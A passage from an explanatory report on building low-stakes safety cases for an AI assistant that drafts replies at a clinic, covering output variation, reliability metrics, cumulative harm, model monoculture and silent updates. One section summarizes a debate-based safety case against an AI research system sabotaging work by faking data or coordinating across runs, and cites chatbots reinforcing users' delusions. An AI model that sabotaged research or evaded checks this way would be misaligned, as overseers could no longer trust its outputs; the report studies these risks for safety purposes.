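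The engineers then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a second serving program adopted the same approach.

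A clinic that rents a model cannot install this fix. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reports that companies offering models over the internet don't guarantee identical outputs. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent et al., 2024) cites people in the industry who said that mixing users' requests may be essential to using the hardware efficiently, so the variation is unlikely to disappear soon.

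The number and type of processors also affect the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, especially for models that reason at length before answering, because an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) warns that suppliers change commercial models without changing the version name. It also cites research in which the formatting of a prompt alone shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

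In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) compared repeating a prompt exactly with rewording it slightly. At temperature zero, the number of distinct answers from GPT-4o-mini was 24% of the number of runs when the prompt was repeated and 57% when it was reworded. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run gave a new answer. Nicholson counted any difference in an answer's wording as a new answer, so these figures do not measure how often the meaning changed.

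| Source of variation | How it could appear at the clinic | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The same message gets a different draft a minute later | The developer, if the model has a temperature setting |
| Rounding and batch size | Drafts differ between a quiet night and a busy Monday | The company that runs the server |
| Different processors | Drafts change when the service moves to new machines | The company that runs the server |
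| Silent model updates | A message that passed in March fails in May | The company that supplies the model |
| Wording | Two patients with the same symptom get different replies | The developer in part, by limiting what patients can type |

### Measuring consistency

The strictest measure is the exact-match rate:

exact-match rate = inputs for which all *N* runs give the same output ÷ all inputs

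Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have made the outputs identical. They measured how often the runs agreed, once for the whole text and once for the answer alone. No model had repeatable accuracy on every task, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

For the clinic, the developer should compare whether the drafts treat the message as urgent, because that is what matters to the patient. Comparing whole texts would be almost useless, since "Tuesday at 10" and "10 on Tuesday" are different texts. Outcomes can be stable even when texts differ. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. The test cases were not always the same, but the success rate was close to 96% each time.

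Two other measures start from *p*, the probability that the system handles a given input correctly in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all of *k* runs is:

success in all k runs = pᵏ

Outcome consistency is the average over all inputs of:

(2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails on an input, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The chance that two runs have the same outcome is halfway between the outcome consistency and 1. At *p* = 0.9, outcome consistency is 0.64 and two runs have the same outcome 82% of the time.

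| Chance of success in one run | Success in five runs out of five | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.00001 | 0.64 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Outcome consistency alone is not evidence of safety, because a system that fails every time is perfectly consistent, and one that succeeds 10% of the time is as consistent as one that succeeds 90% of the time. Measuring success in all *k* runs avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether failures are spread thinly over all inputs or always fall on the same few.

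Models often repeat the same wrong answer. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and called an answer consistent if the model chose it at least nine times. At a low temperature, Llama 3.3 70B was consistently right on 80% of questions and consistently wrong on 18%. Rerunning each question to check the answer would have caught almost none of those errors.

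### Fifteen models and twelve measures

In the broadest study of this kind, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out multi-step tasks from two benchmarks. The 165 tasks in GAIA require web browsing, file handling and reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors.

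They ran every task five times at temperature zero, except with reasoning models, which do not let users set a temperature. They then ran the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, complete with typos and abbreviations, and with changes to data formats and the names of tools. In other runs they made tools fail, for example with timeouts or error messages. They also asked each agent how confident it was, and had GPT-4o look for broken rules in the records. This produced twelve measures in four groups:

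| Group | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
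| | Environment | The same ratio when formats and tool names change |
| | Wording | The same ratio for reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether agents that state 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
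| | Harm severity | One minus the average severity of violations, where they occur |

Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. On the hardest GAIA tasks, some models became more consistent, probably because they failed every time.

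Rewording instructions caused more problems than tool failures. Most models scored near the maximum when tools failed, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA when the instruction was phrased differently. The loss was smaller on τ-bench, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that its short list of permitted actions limits the damage from a misunderstanding. This is another reason to restrict what the clinic's assistant can do.

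The results for broken tools may be good partly because few of the faults reached the agent. The researchers introduced a fault in 20% of calls, but in their published procedure, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would see roughly 2% of calls fail. A developer who uses this method should count the faults that reach the system.

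The agents' confidence poorly predicted their errors. Recent models estimated their overall success rate better than older models did, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at recognising which tasks they would fail. A clinic therefore could not safely rely on the assistant to flag its own doubtful drafts.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, because an average would hide rare disasters, and Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in safety as a constraint in its own right. Their safety score is:

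safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of violations)

A violation counts as 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. The newest models broke rules much less often, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But the score is an average, so an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of them. To support a low-stakes claim, the developer has to report high-severity violations separately.

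The study is also limited because it covers two sets of tasks, one of them very small, and used an AI model to judge violations. With only five runs, its measure of outcome consistency overstates the consistency of unstable systems, since an agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on each run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. These limits don't undermine the main finding, because all the models took the same tests and even the inflated scores were low.

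### What a single test run can miss

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, examined how consistently models refuse harmful requests. Four fairly small models each answered 876 such requests 20 times, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (the numbers that start the software's random draws). Another model sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one kind of answer.

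Changes occurred for 5% to 12% of requests even at temperature zero. Some of them came from the judge. When one of the models, Qwen 2.5, gave five identical answers to a request, the judge still labelled them inconsistently about 6% of the time. A clinic that uses an AI grader should therefore give it some identical drafts to measure how much of the apparent variation comes from the grader.

For one model, Larsen compared a single run with the majority verdict. They agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. But the majority verdict is the wrong standard for a safety case, because it leaves out the rare harmful answers that the developer needs to find. If a model refuses a request 19 times and complies once, the majority verdict is "refuse", and a single run will usually agree with it.

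Suppose the clinic's assistant misreads a particular message about chest pain in 10% of runs. A single test will miss the error 90% of the time, and five tests will all miss it 59% of the time. If the screen has a "regenerate" button and the receptionist views five drafts, there is a 41% chance that at least one is dangerous.

Running each message once does not bias the overall error rate. If the developer tests a large, representative set of messages, the lucky and unlucky runs balance out. But the developer cannot tell from single runs which messages are fragile, and needs to know this to find out whether the filter misses the same ones.

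When the number of test runs is limited, new messages are usually more useful than repeats. Didenko and colleagues cite a model of test reliability in which increasing the runs per question from one to 20 raised a coefficient measuring how well scores generalise only from 0.347 to 0.365. The developer can run the whole test set once and reserve repeated runs for messages that clinicians consider urgent but vague.

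### Does temperature zero solve the problem?

Setting the temperature to zero makes many systems steadier and errors easier to reproduce. In Larsen's experiment, answers changed for an average of 7.8% of requests at a temperature of zero and 19.4% at a temperature of 1. But critics argue that a zero temperature hides variation instead of removing it. Miller, whom Didenko and colleagues quote, warns that lowering the temperature may only turn variation between runs of the same question into variation between questions, or bias the result.

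Suppose 20 of the clinic's urgent messages are borderline, and a single token determines whether the model labels each one "routine" or "urgent". If the model gives "routine" a probability of 40% for each message, sampling at a temperature of 1 produces eight errors on average. At temperature zero, the software always picks the more probable token, so all 20 labels are correct. If the probability of "routine" is 60% instead, sampling at a temperature of 1 produces 12 errors on average, and temperature zero produces 20.

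In the favourable case, a test at temperature zero would give a perfect score on messages that the model is close to misreading. If a patient wrote "a bit tight" instead of "tight", the probability of "routine" might rise from 40% to 55%, and the assistant would go from never misreading the message to always misreading it. Whether the assistant misreads a message is still uncertain, but it now depends on the patient's wording.

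Agreement between runs is also better evidence that an answer is correct when a higher temperature makes the runs more random. Pinhanez and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, at a temperature of 0.3, answered 53% of questions consistently and got 81% of those right. At 0.7, it answered only 25% consistently but got 93% of those right. The effect was much smaller for Llama 3.3 70B, whose accuracy on consistently answered questions rose from 81% to 83% between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, so a developer cannot count on it.

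Setting the temperature to zero may also be impossible or ineffective. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. In long exchanges, small differences accumulate from one reply to the next. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models remained very unreliable over several turns even at temperature zero.

The argument against temperature zero is about what a test reveals, so it doesn't imply that the clinic should run its assistant at a higher temperature. The developer should measure the error rate at the temperature the clinic will use, because the rate can change with temperature. Extra runs at a higher temperature can then show which messages are borderline.

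### What reproducibility adds to a safety case

The clearest benefit of repeatable outputs is that a developer can replay an incident. Suppose a patient with chest pain gets a dangerous reply, and the developer resends the patient's message to the assistant. If the assistant misreads that message in only 10% of runs, the new reply will probably look fine, and the developer may dismiss the incident as a fluke. A repeatable system would give the same wrong reply again, so the developer could find the cause and check whether changing the instructions fixes the error.

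A replay needs the same model version, settings, instructions and calendar as well as the same message, so the clinic should save all of these with every draft. A saved draft is proof of what the receptionist saw, even if the assistant never produces it again. Good records can therefore provide some of the benefits of a repeatable system at much lower cost.

Reproducibility also lets test results carry over from one setting to another. Results from testing the assistant at night on a quiet server apply to a busy Monday morning only if load makes little difference. The developer can check this by running the same test set at both times and comparing how many urgent messages the assistant misreads. The wording of the drafts can differ as long as the error rates match.

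Published results are hard to reproduce when studies leave out details. Baltes and colleagues describe an attempt to repeat 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI models and had published their materials. Only five had supplied enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of AI advice on cancer treatment, found that only three of 31 studies fully reported settings such as temperature. If a safety case omits the same details, a reviewer cannot tell which system the evidence describes.

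An assistant whose outputs are reproducible can still be wrong, and can send every patient with a certain symptom the same dangerous reply. Reproducibility also does little for untested inputs, since even Thinking Machines Lab's fix guarantees only the same answer to the same text.

### When a varying system can still be low-stakes

Variation in outputs does not matter for hazards that pass the assume-failure test, such as wrong dates, so the developer does not need a model that gives the same output each time for that part of the safety case.

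For urgent messages, what matters is whether the errors are random and how they coincide with failures of the barriers. Compare two assistants that each misread 20 of the year's 1,000 urgent messages. One always misreads the same 20, which tend to be vague. The other misreads any urgent message 2% of the time, purely by chance. The filter misses ten urgent messages a year, and the other figures are unchanged:

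| | Always misreads the same 20 | Misreads any message 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Dangerous drafts a year without a filter | 20 | 20 |
| Dangerous drafts a year that get past the filter | 2, if it misses a tenth of the 20 | 0.2 |
| Serious harms a year (limit 0.01) | 0.06 | 0.006 |

The more consistent assistant does ten times as much harm because its errors fall on messages that the filter is also likely to get wrong, whereas purely random errors are unrelated to how the filter works. Real assistants are somewhere in between, because chance affects their output most when a message is vague. A developer who wants to treat the errors as random has to show that they are, by rerunning misread messages and checking whether the assistant usually reads them correctly.

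Repetition is also a useful barrier when errors are random. The clinic could run the assistant three times on each message and send the message to the nurse if any run treats it as urgent. With purely random errors of 2%, all three runs would be wrong only eight times in a million. With fixed errors, the extra runs would catch nothing. The nurse would also receive more false alarms, rising from about 14 a day to as many as 41 if each run wrongly marks 1% of routine messages as urgent.

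Rabanser and colleagues argue that inconsistency matters less when a person approves each output, because an odd suggestion is then "merely annoying, not dangerous". This is reasonable when the person can easily recognise a bad suggestion, but too optimistic for the clinic, which assumes that its receptionist misses 30% of dangerous drafts.

In some uses, the variation itself is the harm. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five. Pinhanez and colleagues note that in many countries, giving different answers to customers with identical questions counts as deception or discrimination. A lost refund is seldom serious, but a tool that scores applications for public permits could deny one person a livelihood and grant it to another with an identical application, even though each decision might look defensible alone.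 The developer of such a tool cannot rely on a low average error rate, and has to show that equal cases get equal results or that a person reconsiders every refusal on its merits.

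## When do small errors add up to serious harm?

A rate of serious harm that one clinic can tolerate may be too high for a company that supplies 1,000 clinics. With a filter in place, the booking assistant leads to 0.006 serious harms a year at one clinic if the filter and the assistant fail independently, or 0.06 if their failures overlap as in the earlier example. Across 1,000 similar clinics, that is 6 or 60 a year. Individually harmless mistakes can also add up to serious harm, for instance when they all affect the same patient.

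### Whose total should the claim cover?

The clinic and the developer need different totals because they make different decisions. The clinic decides whether its own patients will use the assistant. Their risk does not rise when another clinic buys the product, so the clinic can compare its own 0.006 with its limit of 0.01. The developer decides whether to release a version to all its customers. At the lower rate, the chance of at least one serious harm in a year is 0.6% at a single clinic and more than 99% across all thousand.

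One objection to using the developer's total is that it treats identical products differently depending on who sells them. A thousand firms with one customer each could all meet a limit that a single firm with a thousand customers would fail, even though the same number of patients would be harmed. The larger firm's product also does a thousand times as much good as each small firm's. This is a fair reason not to apply the clinic's limit of 0.01 to that total.

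But scale changes which precautions are worth taking. Suppose another month of engineering would halve the harm. That would prevent about one serious harm every 333 years at a single clinic, but three a year across a thousand clinics. It is therefore reasonable to expect a developer to achieve a lower rate of harm per clinic as its sales grow. The developer is also better placed than any one clinic to notice a problem, since the average clinic would wait 167 years for its first case.

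A safety case should therefore give both the rate at each clinic and the total, along with the number of clinics the total assumes. If the developer tolerates one serious harm a year across a thousand clinics, the limit for each clinic is 0.001 a year, and even the better design's rate is six times that. The same design would stay within the total at up to 166 clinics. The scope should therefore include the number of customers as well as the system version and permissions.

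### Rare needs among a billion users

Serious needs that are rare among users can still affect a great many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than one billion people used ChatGPT each week by September 2026. The table applies the 2025 shares to one billion users.

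| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | People a week among one billion |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

The last column is approximate, because the shares are almost a year older than the user count and may have changed. The rows can't be added together, since one person can appear in several. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its count includes some false alarms. But even if the true figure for suicidal planning were a tenth as high, it would still be 150,000 people a week.

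Exposure can also grow while the model stays the same. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported more than 900 million weekly users. Another 100 million users with similar needs would add about 150,000 people to the table's first row.

The number of people harmed depends on how the chatbot responds, and tests show that newer models respond better. In August 2026 Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published results from over 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and users in a mental health crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models also almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Many of the simulated users were designed to be difficult cases, so multiplying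 these percentages by the 700,000 people in the table would probably overstate the harm.

A low rate of bad replies is still not enough by itself. If ChatGPT made matters worse for one in 1,000 of the people in the first row, that would be 1,500 people a week. Even a recipe chatbot with 100,000 weekly users might have such conversations with 15 people a week, if they came up a tenth as often as they do with ChatGPT. Its developer cannot dismiss these conversations as too rare to matter, and has to test how the chatbot responds.

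### Christiano's definition

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a situation "low-stakes" if any small number of decisions can do only a little damage, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. This is close to the cumulative sense of the term. Christiano wanted to separate the problem of giving an AI system the right objective from the problem of preventing sudden catastrophes.

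Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build a safety case on this definition. Its formal version compares the system with an aligned one, meaning one that does what people want from it. The goal is to keep the total loss within a bound:

total loss compared with an aligned system = at most of order ρ × k × √T

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that any single decision can cost.
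- *k* is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before its developer can retrain it on the results of an earlier one.
- *T* is the total number of decisions.

"Of order" means that the true bound may be a fixed multiple of this product. Suppose the multiple is 1, a patient loses at most one hour to a wrong date (so ρ is one hour), and the developer retrains the booking assistant after every 100 messages (so *k* is 100).

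| Messages (*T*) | Bound on the total loss | Average per message |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 million | 100,000 hours | 6 minutes |
| 100 million | 1 million hours | 36 seconds |

In the first row, the bound is no better than the worst case, where the assistant gets every date wrong. After that, each hundredfold increase in messages raises the bound only tenfold, because a system that keeps learning from its errors makes fewer of them. The bound becomes informative once *T* exceeds *k*².

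Having more customers also increases *k*, because *k* counts decisions rather than days. A hundred messages take almost two hours to arrive at one clinic but about six seconds across a thousand clinics. If retraining takes a day, *k* is 1,370 for one clinic and 1.37 million for a thousand. The most damage the assistant could do before a correction, ρ × *k*, rises from 1,370 hours to 1.37 million hours. A developer who sells to more clinics therefore has to find and correct errors faster to keep the same level of protection.

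### What the bound assumes

The first assumption is that someone notices the errors, because the bound requires a perfect training objective, which would register every loss correctly. A patient who turns up on the wrong day will complain, but one who gives up on an appointment after reading an exaggerated waiting time probably will not, so the developer has no complaint to learn from.

Training on people's approval can make this worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such training concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, where results are unusually hard to check, but the same could happen with booking replies if the developer treated every draft the receptionist sent as a good example in training.

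The developer must also be able to retrain the system, and retraining must work. A small company that rents a language model may only be able to rewrite the assistant's instructions. Even if a company trains its own model, the mathematics behind the bound covers only models simpler than neural networks. Christiano expected something similar to hold for neural networks but had no proof.

The last assumption is that no decision does irreversible harm. For wrong dates, a realistic maximum for ρ is an hour. For a message about chest pain, ρ is a death, which the developer cannot make up for by retraining the assistant that evening. The argument can therefore support the clinic's case about dates, waiting times and tone, but not about urgent messages.

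Christiano also warned that a situation can be dangerous even if every decision in it is low-stakes. In a world with so many safeguards that any large change took thousands of small steps, AI systems could still gradually do great damage if people did not understand the steps.

Suppose the clinic's developer retrains the assistant every month on the drafts that receptionists sent unchanged. Busy receptionists prefer short drafts, so the assistant gradually drops the line "Call us if it gets worse". No single reply is wrong without that line, and each month's version differs little from the last. After a year, none of the 500,000 replies contains it, and a few patients whose condition worsened have waited for their appointments instead of calling. To notice the change, someone has to compare this month's replies with those from a year ago, because last month's would look almost the same.

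### How many errors does serious harm take?

Buhl and colleagues' safety case covers an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It sends back something like a research paper, and staff then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking data. To prevent this, the company trains the system through debates, in which AI models argue over an answer and a simulated human judge decides who wins.

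The case rests on four claims. The first three are that the system has learned through training to debate well, that good debating makes it honest in all but a small share of cases, and that continued training during use keeps its error rate below a level ε. The fourth is that an error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome, because serious harm would take at least *Z* bad actions in the same run. Nobody knows which errors the training will miss, so Buhl and colleagues assume every error does as much damage as it could.

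They are concerned with deliberate sabotage, which a low-stakes case leaves to a separate argument, but the same reasoning applies to honest mistakes. They do not put numbers on it. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, ε is 0.001 and *Z* is 10. It then makes one error per run on average, but the chance of ten or more depends heavily on how the errors are related:

| How errors occur | Runs with ten or more errors |
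|---|---|
| Independently of one another | About 1 in 9 million |
| All together, so that a run has either no errors or 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| In batches of ten | About 1 in 10 |

The error rate is the same in every row. By itself, it guarantees only the last figure, because a system that averages one error per run cannot make ten errors in more than a tenth of its runs. In general:

share of runs with at least Z errors ≤ number of actions × ε ÷ Z

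A claim to do better than this needs evidence that the errors are not clustered. One reason to expect clusters is that a wrong assumption early in a research project can spoil every later step. Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the debate sketch, argue that AI systems with shared training may produce more correlated research than people do.

Even if errors are independent, the result depends heavily on the inputs. Doubling ε to 0.002 raises the chance of ten or more errors from 1 in 9 million to about 1 in 22,000. If ε stays at 0.001 but serious harm takes only three bad actions instead of ten, about one run in 12 reaches that number. The developer therefore needs good evidence for *Z*, which is harder to get than evidence for an error rate because people have to imagine every route to harm.

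Buhl and colleagues name several defeaters. The system may become more capable through continued training, so that fewer bad actions are enough to cause serious harm. It may do harm slowly, through statements that are misleading but not false. Staff may not follow the safety procedures. Errors may also accumulate from one run to the next if the reset fails or the runs are coordinated in some other way. At one error per run, ten errors would accumulate in only ten runs on average. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

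### Several small errors for the same patient

The clinic has no equivalent of the reset, because a patient's condition carries over from one message to the next. For the patient with the infected wound, a one-day delay does no serious harm but a three-day delay may, so *Z* is 3. The three errors can add up to that harm only if they all affect the same patient.

Suppose 1,000 patients a year each write three times about a wound, and the assistant misreads 2% of these messages. If the errors are independent, it misreads all three messages from 0.02³ of the patients, or 0.008 patients a year. But a patient who calls the wound "a bit sore" on Monday will probably use similar words on Wednesday. If the assistant always misreads certain descriptions, and patients keep to the same description, it misreads all three messages from 2% of them, or 20 patients a year. The developer can find out which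 figure is closer by testing sequences of messages from the same patients, but not by testing separate messages.

General chatbots have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless until someone reads it alongside an earlier conversation. OpenAI now has a model write short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases that spanned several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes.

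More simply, the clinic could show the receptionist the patient's last few messages beside the new one. It could also refer patients to the nurse if they write about the same symptom three times in a week. Neither barrier depends on the assistant reading any single message correctly, although the second needs a program that recognises when two messages are about the same symptom.

### The same bias, repeated

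Random errors partly cancel out, while errors in the same direction add up. If 1,000 estimates of waiting time are each wrong by one minute, and each is equally likely to be too high or too low, the total error is typically about 32 minutes. If all of them are one minute too high, the total error is 1,000 minutes.

Small errors that add up matter most when an AI system affects people's rights. Suppose a tool scores applications for public permits from 0 to 100, the scores are spread evenly, and the pass mark is 60. If the tool scores everyone in one group two points too low, the group's pass rate falls from 40% to 38%. Of its 10,000 applicants, 200 are wrongly refused a permit, and some of them may lose their livelihood. If the tool instead scored a random half of the group two points too high and the other half two points too low, 100 people would wrongly fail and 100 would wrongly pass,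 but the group's pass rate would stay at 40%.

An official who reads one of these files is unlikely to notice anything wrong, because two careful people could easily differ by two points. The bias shows up only when many results are compared. An office with 500 applicants from each of two groups could not distinguish a gap of two percentage points from chance, but an office with 10,000 from each could. The developer can combine results from many offices, so it is better placed to look for bias than any of its customers, provided that the offices record which group applicants belong to and share the results.

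A gap does not prove bias, since the groups' applications may differ in relevant ways. The developer can test for bias more directly by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for details that indicate the group.

### Different firms, the same mistakes

One rejected job application is rarely a serious harm, but rejection by every employer may be. Such widespread rejection becomes more likely if employers use AI systems that make the same mistakes. *Monoculture* is the usual term for many organisations relying on the same or similar models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation but still leave society worse off, because the failures coincide.

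Buying models from different suppliers gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, but also among more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Firms that each choose one of the best models may therefore end up with much the same mistakes.

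Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a varied set, around 20% got none. If all the firms used a single model that gave them the same ranking, 75% would get none.

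Not all of the rejections in the 20% are mistakes, because some applicants are unsuitable for the job and 20 competent recruiters would all turn them down too. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, since about as many people get hired and those with several offers can choose between them. That is a reasonable point about the average applicant, but the applicants the model shuts out don't get those offers.

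There is also a dispute about how to measure monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although the models may have met some of the answers in training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that any such finding depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions the researchers include. By the simplest standard, two models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ should agree on whether they get a question right this often:

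p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, we should expect them to agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 82% of questions. But if a tenth of the questions are so hard that every model fails them, the two will agree every time, even if they have nothing else in common.

The objection matters less for a safety case than for explaining why models agree, because an applicant whom every firm wrongly rejects suffers the same harm whether the cause is shared training data or an unusual CV. The developer needs to know how often its system fails the same people as its competitors' systems. It can estimate this by running several models on the same applications and having people judge the applications that every model rejects. An employer cannot estimate this from its own records, which show only its own rejections.

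### Loss of skill

Even correct outputs can contribute to serious harm if people forget how to work without them. Buhl and colleagues say that a version of their system that advises researchers would need a separate safety case, covering risks that include declining human performance through overreliance. At the clinic, a receptionist who has read good drafts for two years may become slower to recognise an urgent message, and new staff who have always had drafts may never learn to recognise one.

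If the receptionist began to miss more than half of the dangerous drafts, even the design with an independent filter would exceed the clinic's limit. The assistant's error rate would not have changed, so no test of the assistant would reveal the receptionist's decline. That decline would matter even more during an outage, when staff would have to sort about 1,370 messages a day without the assistant.

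We have no measurement here of how quickly such skills decline, so the clinic has to measure this itself. Every few months, it can ask staff to sort a sample of old messages without drafts, and count how many urgent ones they miss. It needs to run the first test before switching the assistant on, so that it has a baseline for comparison.

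## What makes a low-stakes claim lapse after release?

A low-stakes claim lapses when something it depends on changes, even if nobody has come to harm. For example, a receptionist's skill may decline. The supplier may also replace the model, the developer may rewrite the instructions, or the clinic may give the assistant new permissions or open the booking form to new groups of patients. The test results then come from a system or setting that is no longer in use. To keep the claim, the developer and the clinic have to keep checking what it depends on and decide in advance what would make them retest the assistant or switch it off.

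### Changes that nobody announces

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a claim about a deployed system "can lapse without an obvious failure". It lists software updates, new tools, new users and newly discovered hazards among the relevant changes. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change in what the system is allowed to do may require re-evaluating the whole system. Pan and colleagues likewise say that whoever changes a prompt or workflow should record the change and retest the affected parts, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer be valid.

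A low-stakes claim can lapse without any change to the software. Suppose the clinic merges with a practice for older patients and urgent messages rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, while the assistant, the filter and the receptionist perform exactly as before. If the filter and the assistant fail independently, the expected number of serious harms doubles from 0.006 to 0.012 a year, which is over the limit of 0.01.

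Other changes happen where the developer cannot see them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, but only two published a list of which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. These results show what the companies disclose, not how often they change a model without telling anyone.

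The clinic's assistant already stops drafting when the model's version identifier changes, but this check relies on the supplier to change the identifier whenever the model changes. The developer can also send the same test messages every night and compare the results with those from before release. The supplier's contract has to allow this, and Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. The developer also cannot keep the same model indefinitely, because suppliers retire old ones. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, although Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September.

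### Comparing two versions

When a new version arrives, the developer needs to know which messages it handles differently. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure:

drift = share of requests for which the new version chooses a different outcome

An outcome here is a type of response, such as answering a message or passing it to a person. Suppose the old version misreads 20 of 1,000 urgent test messages, and the new version misreads a different 20. The error rate is still 2%, but the outcome has changed for 40 messages, so the drift is 4%. Someone should read those 40. If the filter misses two of the messages that only the new version misreads, and none of those that the old version misread, the clinic can now expect 0.06 serious harms a year, but a developer who compared only the error rates would have approved the update.

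*RADE* points out that drift can be an improvement, and that the measure does not detect changes in content when the type of response stays the same. For example, both versions might treat a question about breakfast before an operation as routine, but only the new one gives the wrong answer. The developer therefore has to grade the drafts as well. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on new kinds of input as well as the fixed set, since a version can do well on familiar messages and badly on others.

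### Indicators with an owner and a threshold

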